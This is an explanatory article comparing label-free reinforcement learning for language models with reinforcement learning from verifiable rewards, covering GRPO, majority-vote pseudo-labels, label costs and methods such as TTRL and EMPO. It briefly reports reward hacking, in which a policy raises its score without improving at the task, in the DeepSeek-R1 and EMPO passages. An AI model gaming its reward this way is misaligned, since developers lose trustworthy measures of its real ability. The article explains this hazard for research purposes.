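# Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning for Language Models and How It Differs from Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards

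## How reinforcement learning works with and without ground-truth answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a way to train language models, usually on mathematics or programming problems, by having a program mark their answers. The model attempts each problem several times, the program compares every attempt with a known correct answer, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 models among RLVR's successes.

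Unsupervised, or label-free, reinforcement learning keeps most of this procedure but doesn't use known answers. The reward is instead based on how much the model's attempts agree with one another, how confident the model is in them, or a check that needs no answer key. This is useful because correct answers cost money, and for sufficiently hard problems nobody has them. But a popular or confident answer can be wrong, and training then reinforces the mistake. Most of the published evidence on how often this happens comes from open models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters doing mathematics.

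### The training loop

For any question, a language model defines a probability for every possible response. Researchers call the model, seen in this way, a policy. One pass of RLVR changes the policy as follows:

1. Take a question from a training set in which every question has a gold label, meaning a trusted correct answer.
2. Sample a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the current policy.
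3. Extract the final answer from each rollout by a fixed rule.
4. Compare it with the gold label, and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. Convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rollout did better or worse than its group.
6. Update the model's parameters so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

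*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) ran this loop on a model far larger than those in most label-free studies. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Mathematical answers had to appear in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find them, and programs were run against prepared test cases. A second reward of equal weight went to responses that put their reasoning between designated tags, but neither reward scored the content of the reasoning. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

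Step 3, extracting the answer, can determine the reward. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) could take the last number in a response as the answer to a grade-school word problem. For competition problems, they tried three extraction rules because models often ignored the requested format, and this looser matching sometimes raised benchmark scores by up to 10 points. A label-free method that counts votes depends on this step even more, because the same rule determines whether "1/2" and "0.5" count as one answer or two.

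For steps 5 and 6 most researchers in this field use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. If the rewards in a group have mean m and standard deviation s, the rollout with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

and every token of that rollout inherits it. The update weights each token's advantage by the ratio between its new and old probabilities, and clips the ratio so that one step cannot move the policy too far. The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's own average for that purpose and saves the memory.

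Most versions also keep the policy near a reference model by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty's weight is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, while *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. This choice matters more without gold labels, because the penalty is one of the few parts of the training loop that limit the effect of a mistaken reward.

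The advantage formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from. The first GRPO experiments used a learned reward model, a separate network that scores responses. DeepSeek's later work used rules and answer keys, and label-free training uses yet another source.

### One group of rollouts under two rewards

*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with a problem in which the model must find the integer from 0 to 17 that differs from −11213141 by a multiple of 18. The correct answer is 13, but the most common answer among the model's rollouts was 4.

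Suppose the correct answer to a problem, its gold label, is 13, and in a group of eight rollouts, five answer 4, two answer 13 and one answers 7. RLVR gives a reward of 1 to the two rollouts that answer 13. The majority-vote reward gives 1 to the five that answer 4, because 4 is the most common answer. Here 4 is a pseudo-label, an answer that the model produced and that training treats as correct. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) writes both rewards in the same notation, and they differ only in whether the extracted answer must equal the gold label or the majority answer.

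The advantages depend on the fraction p of rollouts in the group that have reward 1. Each of those rollouts gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and each of the others gets −√(p/(1−p)). With gold labels p is 2/8, and with the vote it is 5/8.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Gold reward | Advantage | Vote reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 13 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −1.29 |
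| 7 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.29 |

With the gold label, the update strongly reinforces the two correct rollouts because success was rare in this group. With the vote, the same two rollouts get a penalty more than twice as large as a wrong answer gets with the gold label. The update lowers the probability of every token in them, including the sound modular arithmetic, and reinforces the five rollouts that ended in 4. The two rewards match for only one of the eight rollouts, the one that answered 7.

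Now suppose the correct answer, 13, appears five times, 4 appears twice, and 7 appears once. The vote picks 13, so every rollout gets the same reward as it would with the gold label. For a single group, majority-vote training without labels therefore produces the same update as RLVR whenever the majority answer is correct.

Whether a larger group would have made 13 the majority answer in the first case depends on why 4 won. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. Either the policy favours a wrong answer, or it favours the right one but a small sample happened to produce a wrong majority. For questions with only two possible answers, the paper shows that the chance of the majority differing from the answer the policy favours is at most exp(−2mγ²), where m is the number of rollouts and γ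 is the distance between the probability of a correct answer and one half. If the policy is right 60% of the time, the bound is about 0.28 for 64 rollouts and below 0.01 for 256, so more sampling makes a wrong majority unlikely. But if the policy is right 40% of the time, 256 rollouts make the wrong pseudo-label nearly certain. The votes alone do not reveal whether the policy favours the right answer, because a large majority can form around a wrong answer too.

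If all eight rollouts give the same answer, they all get the same reward. Every reward minus the mean is then zero, so GRPO gets no signal from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations such as *AgentMath* add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens with gold labels. If every rollout answers 4 when the correct answer is 13, all eight rewards are zero, and GRPO has no signal to move the model towards 13.

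The two rewards differ again when every answer in a group is wrong but the answers are not all the same. If five answers are 4 and three are 7, gold labels give only zeros and therefore no reward signal, whereas the majority vote still pushes the policy towards 4. If all eight answers are different, the winner of the vote is close to random. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints code for its majority-vote reward in which the answer that came first wins a tie, and in this group of eight that answer would get an advantage of about +2.65.

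### What label-free training drops and what it keeps

Reinforcement learning without ground-truth answers only requires removing the gold label from the reward. Zuo et al. replace it with a short function that extracts the answers, counts them and compares each one with the most common answer. The rest of their method is ordinary GRPO. He et al. define the wider field as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks with "proxy reward signals derived without relying on human efforts".

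Training without labels still requires a pretrained model, because the answer the vote favours comes from that model's earlier training. Some experiments start from models that have already had supervised instruction or RLVR. The method also usually needs questions that people wrote. He and colleagues train on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and leave its gold labels out of the reward in the label-free runs. Somebody still had to choose problems with a single checkable answer, which is itself a kind of supervision. Some systems generate their own questions, but these are less common.

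Voting also requires an answer format that lets a rule decide whether two responses give the same answer. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no such rule. Five essays, for example, have no majority answer. Labels can also influence training through the validation set. The same team tracks its label-free runs by measuring accuracy on AIME and AMC competition problems with known answers. Those labels never enter the reward, but anyone who uses the accuracy curve to decide when to stop training has still used labels.

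Two related methods also work without an answer key, and papers sometimes discuss them alongside label-free training. The first is learning from human preferences, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward for training the policy. The questions don't need known correct answers, but the reward still depends on human judgement.

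*DeepSeek-R1* shows how RLHF-style rewards and RLVR can sit side by side in one system. For reasoning problems DeepSeek-AI used only rules, on the ground that learned reward models invite reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to raise its score without getting better at the task. For general requests it trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs and a safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. Even then it used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. (Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the helpfulness pairs, so "human preference" is a loose description of that reward.)

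The other related method is general self-rewarding, in which a model grades the quality of its own open-ended responses. He et al. exclude it because there is no correct answer for the grade to approximate. This exclusion is useful in practice because researchers can use the gold labels on a verifiable task to measure how often the label-free reward was right, which they can't do with a grade for a poem.

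### Intrinsic and external rewards

He et al. divide label-free rewards by their source. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs and probabilities. It may compare several rollouts, as the majority vote does, or score a single rollout, favouring responses to which the model assigns high probability. An external reward also depends on something other than the model's outputs and probabilities.

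Ordinary text can provide ground-truth answers without human annotation. If the model has to predict the next words of an existing document, the document's actual next words are the answer. Other external rewards rely on checking a solution, which is often much easier than finding one. For example, an antiderivative may be hard to find, but a program can test a proposed one numerically at a few points. Similarly, proof checkers such as Lean can verify a proposed formal proof.

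The modulo problem shows why this distinction matters. In that group of rollouts, 4 is the most common answer, and a confidence score might well favor it too. But a program can add 11213141 to each candidate and test whether the sum is divisible by 18. For 13, the sum is 11213154, which is 18 times 622953. For 4, the division leaves a remainder of 9. Someone has to write a test for this type of question, but the check needs no gold label, and its result stays the same however strongly the policy comes to prefer 4. He and colleagues base much of their case for external rewards on this independence from the policy.

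RLVR and label-free training overlap. Reinforcement learning against a proof checker fits the usual description of both, because the checker needs no answer key. For code, the classification depends on where the tests come from. Tests that people wrote for a particular problem serve much the same purpose as a gold label, but tests that a system generates by running its own programs do not. He and colleagues also classify self-verification, in which the model checks its own finished answer, as an external reward, because it relies on checking being easier than solving. That seems generous, since a reward based on the model's own verdict is intrinsic in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it turns out to be more reliable than a vote.

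### Where the methods came from

Majority voting began as a way to answer questions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling several lines of reasoning and taking the most common final answer, and suggested using the results as training data in future work.

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues sampled 32 lines of reasoning per question from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, and fine-tuned it on those that reached the majority answer. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning. They also found that majority answers with more votes were more often correct, an assumption that later voting methods rely on. The prompts still contained a few worked examples written by people.

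This was supervised fine-tuning, which differs from the loop above in two ways. The model learns to imitate the winning responses but isn't trained against the losing ones. The vote also takes place only once, before training, whereas reinforcement learning repeats it with the updated policy at every step, so an early error can influence the next vote.

*Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning proper to label-free training. A model answered unlabeled questions, a frozen copy of the original model judged whether each answer was correct or rated its quality from 1 to 10, and PPO trained the answering model on those judgements. The paper reports a 5.6% increase in answer accuracy on reasoning tasks. The models had only 80 to 780 million parameters. The method also covered translation and summarization,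 so it belongs partly to label-free training on verifiable tasks and partly to general self-rewarding.

Lambert and colleagues introduced the name RLVR in November 2024, after both of these experiments. Their method kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts with ground truth, covering mathematics and instructions whose constraints a program can check. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. They presented RLVR as a simplification of earlier work, some of which had already used answer matching to train mathematical skills.

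*Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) groups the PaLM experiment, the self-rewarding work of 2024 and *TTRL* together as self-training methods. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues used the vote from the 2022 experiments as the reward in a GRPO loop. They trained the model on unlabeled benchmark questions and then scored it on the same benchmarks, a practice known as test-time training.

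## What ground-truth answers cost and when they run out

The usual argument for training without labels is that labels are expensive. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, call them "often prohibitively expensive" to acquire, and He and colleagues speak of "prohibitively high human costs", but neither paper gives a figure. The claim is false for contest mathematics, where the answers are already on the web. It is more plausible where a laboratory has to pay a lawyer or a physicist for each answer. For some questions, even experts can't provide reliable answers.

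### Answers that already exist

Mathematics contests publish their answers. The problems in DAPO-17k, the set that He and colleagues used, come from contest sites, and its makers converted the answers to integers so that a simple rule could check a model's answers against them. DeepScaleR, a similar set of about 40,000 problems, draws on the AIME, the AMC and other collections. Collecting and cleaning the problems took work, but anyone can now download both sets with the answers attached and reuse them in any number of training runs at no cost for labels.

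A label-free run on DAPO-17k saves no money, because researchers already have the answers and hide them to simulate a shortage. Most of the evidence for label-free training comes from math, the subject where labels are most plentiful.

New mathematics questions are cheap too. For an article published by the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell them training tasks. They report that mathematics tasks are relatively easy to produce because they need only a question with a checkable answer, and no simulated software. One interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking, and another said that training on them transfers less well to other abilities. A program can also generate questions together with their answers, but Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that such tasks are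 less diverse and give weaker reward signals.

Free labels run out in one sense, because a question that every rollout answers correctly gives no training signal. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested discarding a task once the pass rate reaches about 70%. As a model improves, its pass rate exceeds that upper limit on more of the tasks in any fixed set.

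Removing the labels doesn't solve this problem, because a unanimous vote gives no training signal either. The laboratory needs harder questions with either reward, and the vote is more likely to be wrong on harder questions.

### Answers that experts must be paid to write

Outside contest mathematics and some kinds of programming, somebody usually has to write the answer. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bottleneck is worse in specialized fields, where few people have the expertise. Hourly rates vary widely. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At the lower end, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows a former journalist who answered an advertisement for writing work starting at $45 an hour. Several hundred people on the project were inventing questions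 a user might ask a chatbot, then writing an ideal answer to each and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Three hours of work on one question would cost $135 at the lower rate and $1,200 at the attorney's. The laboratory pays more, because the supplier keeps a share. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information. If that share holds for both kinds of work, the laboratory pays roughly $200 to $1,800 per question.

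Barber and Denain found nearly the same range by interviewing people in the industry. Several put the price of a reinforcement learning task at $200 to $2,000. One founder said $20,000 was possible but rare, and the article links that figure to especially complex software engineering tasks. These prices cover both the prompt and the grader, which may be a test suite or a model that applies written criteria.

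Some tasks also need an environment, the software in which the model acts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Two founders said that customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

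Prices in China look similar, though for a different product. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that records of how users behave in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and complete records of someone doing a piece of work for about 10,000 yuan. These records show a model what people did, but they don't necessarily contain an answer that a program could check. The article also describes buyers who have begun to calculate their return on these purchases and who blacklist suppliers after finding their data disorganized.

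At $200 to $2,000 per question, a newly commissioned set the size of DAPO-17k would cost between $3.4 million and $34 million. For a university group that is prohibitive. For the largest laboratories it is a small purchase, as their other spending shows:

- Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, according to 茄子. The total includes evaluation work as well as training data.
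- The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Nobody has separated out the part that goes to reinforcement learning.
- Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, The Information reported in September 2025. The investment firm behind Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates the company's actual spending with coding and computer-use suppliers at tens of millions a year.

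The two Anthropic figures differ by a factor of ten or more. One is a plan that the company may not have carried out, and the other is an investor's estimate for two kinds of supplier, so actual spending could be far from both. Even the larger figure is small compared with spending on computation. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first six months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would equal less than 6% of the compute and infrastructure expense. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to a figure relayed by the technology news site The Decoder.

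Money may not be the tightest constraint. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says that Mercor, which Foody runs, has more than five million experts in its network, and that demand for specialized knowledge grows as models improve. Foody is a seller in this market, but one of the founders whom Barber and Denain interviewed also said that experts are fairly easy to find, and that managing them and checking their work is the hard part. One researcher worried about contractors who quietly use language models to do the job, which would mean that laboratories pay expert rates for pseudo-labels.

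### Answers that no expert can supply reliably

Questions written by experts can stop being useful quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. The best model scored about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after it opened. Benchmarks are for testing, but a training set of the same difficulty would now give such a model almost no signal.

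Mathematicians may still have more to teach models, since they knew the answers to the Tier 4 problems and may be able to write harder ones. The claim that human supervision will eventually fail therefore depends on a further argument about label errors.

Suppose that 5% of the gold labels are wrong, and that these errors are independent of the model's. When the model is wrong on 20% of the questions, the label is wrong in about 17% of the cases where exactly one of the two is right. When the model is wrong on only 2%, that share rises to about 72%, so most of the answers that the reward marks wrong are right. Better experts can lower the 5%, but not below the best experts' own error rate, and an open research question may have no label at all.

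Faulty answer keys are already a practical problem. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs that people had screened for quality, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantive faults in 59.4%. These faults came from imperfect test design, which more careful work could fix, so labels can be the weakest part of the training loop well before people become unable to judge software.

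These problems with gold labels don't by themselves justify using votes or confidence scores instead. On a question that no expert can answer, the majority vote helps only if the policy already favours the right answer, and the votes alone don't reveal whether it does. He et al. conclude that intrinsic rewards cannot consistently take a model beyond what it already knows, and they look instead to external checks such as programs. Experts can often check solutions they couldn't have found, which also delays the point at which human supervision fails.

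The experiments on contest mathematics can't settle the matter because people already knew all the answers. A more direct test would use questions that experts get wrong today but that will be answered later, for instance by a laboratory measurement.

### Extra rollouts against labels

Label-free training can reduce the need for reference answers but use more computation. Yang and colleagues say that the need for both reference answers and rollouts limits RLVR. The extra computation in label-free training comes from sampling more rollouts than the update needs, which makes the vote on the answer less noisy.

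Let n be the number of extra rollouts per question, T the number of tokens in each, c the price of a token and u the number of times that training uses the question. A laboratory buys a label once, but it repeats the vote at each use because the policy has changed. The two cost the same when the price of a label is

B = u × n × T × c

If the label costs more than B, voting is cheaper. If it costs less, the label is.

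In August 2025, Erdil and his co-authors estimated the cost of long rollouts, assuming 64 rollouts per task and $15 per million output tokens, xAI's price for Grok 4 at the time. They put typical attempts at the hardest tasks at about 100,000 tokens and expected 500,000 within a year. At 500,000 tokens, a task costs $480 in computation per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They therefore argue that a laboratory should also spend a few thousand dollars on making each task, because a poor task wastes the computation.

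Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks. The estimate is probably too high, because the price of access includes the seller's margin, which a laboratory using its own hardware doesn't pay. They also attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but its published run used 16. With 16 rollouts, the cost over five runs falls to $600.

The table below uses their token price for the long tasks. For a small model on contest mathematics, it assumes 4,000 tokens per rollout, $0.20 per million tokens and ten passes through the data. It also assumes that RLVR needs 16 rollouts per question and that the vote uses either 64 (48 extra) or 256 (240 extra).

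| Setting | Cost of one rollout | Uses | B with 48 extra | B with 240 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, contest mathematics | $0.0008 | 10 | $0.38 | $1.92 |
| Large model, 100,000 tokens | $1.50 | 5 | $360 | $1,800 |
| Large model, 500,000 tokens | $7.50 | 5 | $1,800 | $9,000 |

For a small model, using an existing answer costs nothing and saves less than $2 per question compared with voting. An answer that an expert must write costs far more than the $1.92 for voting, so voting is much cheaper. With a large model and long rollouts, a task priced at $200 to $2,000 can cost about as much as the extra rollouts or less, so buying the label can be cheaper. Most published label-free experiments fall under the first case, and their computing costs are of little use for estimating costs in the other two.

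B falls to zero if the vote counts only the 16 rollouts of the ordinary update. A laboratory could also vote once and reuse the stored result, which divides B by the number of uses but keeps any early mistake. The $200 to $2,000 is the price of a whole task, including the question, which label-free training still needs, so the saving is only the part of the price that pays for the answer. Many long tasks, such as repairing a program, don't end in a short answer that a rule could compare across rollouts, so a vote may not be possible.

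The formula also treats a vote as equal to a label, which favours the vote. When Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, accuracy rose at first and then fell quickly, while masking the wrong pseudo-labels kept it stable. A label can therefore be worth buying for well above B if it corrects a wrong vote. A laboratory can also label only some of its questions. The same team bought answers for 20% of the questions and came much closer to fully supervised training. For 17,000 questions at $200 each, labelling 20% would reduce the bill from $3.4 million to $680,000.

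## Rewarding agreement among a model's answers

Majority voting became a common label-free reward after Zuo and colleagues published test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) in April 2025. Later methods change how much reward each answer receives or which questions the model trains on, but most still depend on frequent answers being correct more often than rare ones.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

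TTRL is a form of test-time training, so the scores below come from the same questions that the model trained on. Zuo and colleagues ran this procedure separately on each benchmark:

1. Take a question and sample 64 responses from the current policy.
2. Extract the 64 final answers and use the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give a reward of 1 to those that match the pseudo-label and 0 to the rest.
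4. Update the policy on these 32 with GRPO.
5. Repeat with the updated policy, for 10 rounds on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME 2024.

The larger pool makes the vote steadier, and training on only half of it saves computation. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four options each, and the other benchmarks contain math problems.

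| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training can raise a model's accuracy above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, even though the vote is the only source of reward. On AMC, single responses from the trained 1.5B model were more accurate than the starting model's majority vote over 16 responses, by over 20 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to repeating the vote during training, so that the pseudo-labels improve as the policy does. Training on one question can also help with another. In a paper on the reliability of majority votes,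 Wang and colleagues tracked individual MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training, the model solved about 90% of the problems that its first majority vote had got right, and some that the vote had got wrong.

Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. On the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% before training, with responses averaging 2,339 tokens against a limit of 3,072. After training, it scored 71.2% with responses averaging 624 tokens. The untrained model was probably rambling or running out of tokens, and the vote rewards responses that reach an answer. The gain shrank from 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest, which the team attributes to the model's lack of prior knowledge.

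*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) compares voting without any training to TTRL for two 7-billion-parameter models on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised accuracy from 45.9% to 73.4% and TTRL raised it to 77.0%, so training mostly taught the model to match the vote's accuracy with a single response. Training added much more beyond voting for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose accuracy rose from 56.0% to 65.5% with voting and to 83.8% with TTRL.

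The original paper found that TTRL on MATH-500 came close to training on the same questions with gold labels. In their experiments, Vakada and colleagues found a gap of only 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model used in the original comparison, but 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's votes were already close to the gold labels.

### Why wrong pseudo-labels can still give mostly correct rewards

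On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first pseudo-labels were right for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that gold labels would have given. When the pseudo-label is wrong, a rollout with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". This was common because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all predictions.

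The 92% reward accuracy overstates how informative the rewards were, because the starting model answered correctly about 13% of the time, so giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate. For the 63% of questions with a wrong pseudo-label, every reward of 1 went to a wrong answer. GRPO also gives those rollouts large advantages because they are rare. If 16.6% of a group matches the pseudo-label, each matching rollout gets an advantage of about +2.2. Accuracy on AIME still tripled, so the correct pseudo-labels evidently outweighed the wrong ones, but the reward accuracy doesn't explain why.

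### Rewarding an answer by its share of the vote

If one answer gets 32 out of 64 votes, a majority vote treats an answer with 31 votes the same as an answer with one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this loss of information.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a softer reward in a method called entropy minimized policy optimization (EMPO). EMPO clusters responses with equivalent final answers, and each response's reward is the fraction of the group's responses in its cluster. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, where five answered 4, two gave the correct 13 and one answered 7, the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. GRPO turns these into advantages of +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. With the majority vote, 13 and 7 both got −1.29. EMPO still pushes the model towards 4, but it penalizes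 the correct answer a little less than the majority vote does and the rarest answer more.

The group's average reward equals the sum of the squared shares, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when all the responses agree. EMPO therefore has the same end point as the majority vote. Its developers recognized that a model could raise this reward by repeating a frequent wrong answer. As a precaution, they compute the entropy of the shares,

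H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of cluster j, and leave out questions for which H is very high or very low. A high value means the answers are too scattered to trust, and a low value means the model already agrees with itself.

The main TTRL results come from the training questions, although Zuo and colleagues also found gains on benchmarks that the model hadn't trained on. EMPO's main results are average accuracies over five separate mathematics benchmarks, after training on 20,000 problems with seven responses each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with gold labels. Three extra problems out of 40 on one benchmark, AMC23, account for EMPO's whole lead, so the result doesn't show that EMPO is better than training with labels. For the 1.5B model, the averages were 42.1% with EMPO and 42.0% with GRPO.

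### How many rollouts a reliable vote needs

The reliability of a vote depends on the margin, which is the probability that the model gives the correct answer minus the probability that it gives the most likely wrong one. Vakada and colleagues consider a question with K possible answers and a positive margin Δ. If the G rollouts are independent, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label is at most

(K − 1) exp(−GΔ²/2)

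The exponential is an upper bound on the chance that one particular wrong answer overtakes the correct one in the sample, and K − 1 is the number of wrong answers. For two possible answers, the formula is the same as the earlier bound from Wang and colleagues.

With five possible answers and 64 rollouts, a margin of 0.4 gives a bound of about 2.4%. A margin of 0.2 gives a bound of 111%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 220 rollouts at a margin of 0.2 and 877 at a margin of 0.1, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

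The bound is pessimistic. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 36% of the time and each of four wrong answers 16% of the time, so the margin is 0.2. With 64 rollouts, the majority answer is wrong about 4% of the time, by a normal approximation. TTRL's 64 votes are therefore often enough even where the bound gives no guarantee, as long as the correct answer is the most likely one.

As with two possible answers, when the model's most likely answer is wrong, more rollouts make the vote more certain to pick it. The formula then bounds the chance that the vote picks any other answer. Suppose the eight-rollout group reflects the model's true probabilities: 62.5% for 4, 25% for 13 and 12.5% for 7. The answer 4 leads by 0.375, so a vote over 64 rollouts picks it at least 97.8% of the time. With 256 rollouts, the chance of any other result is below one in ten million. A small group is more likely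 to produce a majority for 13 by chance.

Vakada and colleagues checked the prediction on 64 MATH-500 problems, with up to 64 rollouts each. Pseudo-labels were more accurate with more rollouts and on problems where the most common answer had a larger lead over the second. MATH-500 is a favourable test because these models' majority answers on it are usually right.

### Majority bias and sampling variation

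Wang and colleagues also express their two causes of a wrong majority in a formula. Let B be 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. This is majority bias. Let V be the chance that the majority in a sample differs from the model's most likely answer, which is sampling variation. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong pseudo-label is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

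So U equals V if the most likely answer is right, and 1 − V if it is wrong. More rollouts reduce V, so the error rate across a dataset approaches the share of questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Their experiments show both kinds of error. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on AMC, increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 and then 64 made the pseudo-labels less variable and the accuracy curve steadier. With the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2025 AIME, almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout training, and the most common answer's share of each group rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and then receives more votes in the next round.

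The results for TTRL on the 2025 AIME suggest that the starting model's ability matters a great deal. All five models trained on the same 30 questions:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.3% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.8% | collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 8.0% | 15.2% |

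Five models and 30 questions are too few to establish a threshold. The 3.3% is still suggestive, because it equals one question in 30, which is what a model would score if training had left it with a single answer to each question and only one of those answers was right.

Majority bias can also affect one type of question while the overall score improves. Vakada and colleagues trained a vision-language model on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about images. After training, the model answered 0 to all 49 questions about the age gap between people. This changed the score by only one problem, so accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

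Because majority bias can't be detected from the votes, Wang and colleagues designed their method to address only sampling variation, by making smaller updates when the majority is weak. Their method also collapsed on the 2025 AIME with the two weakest models.

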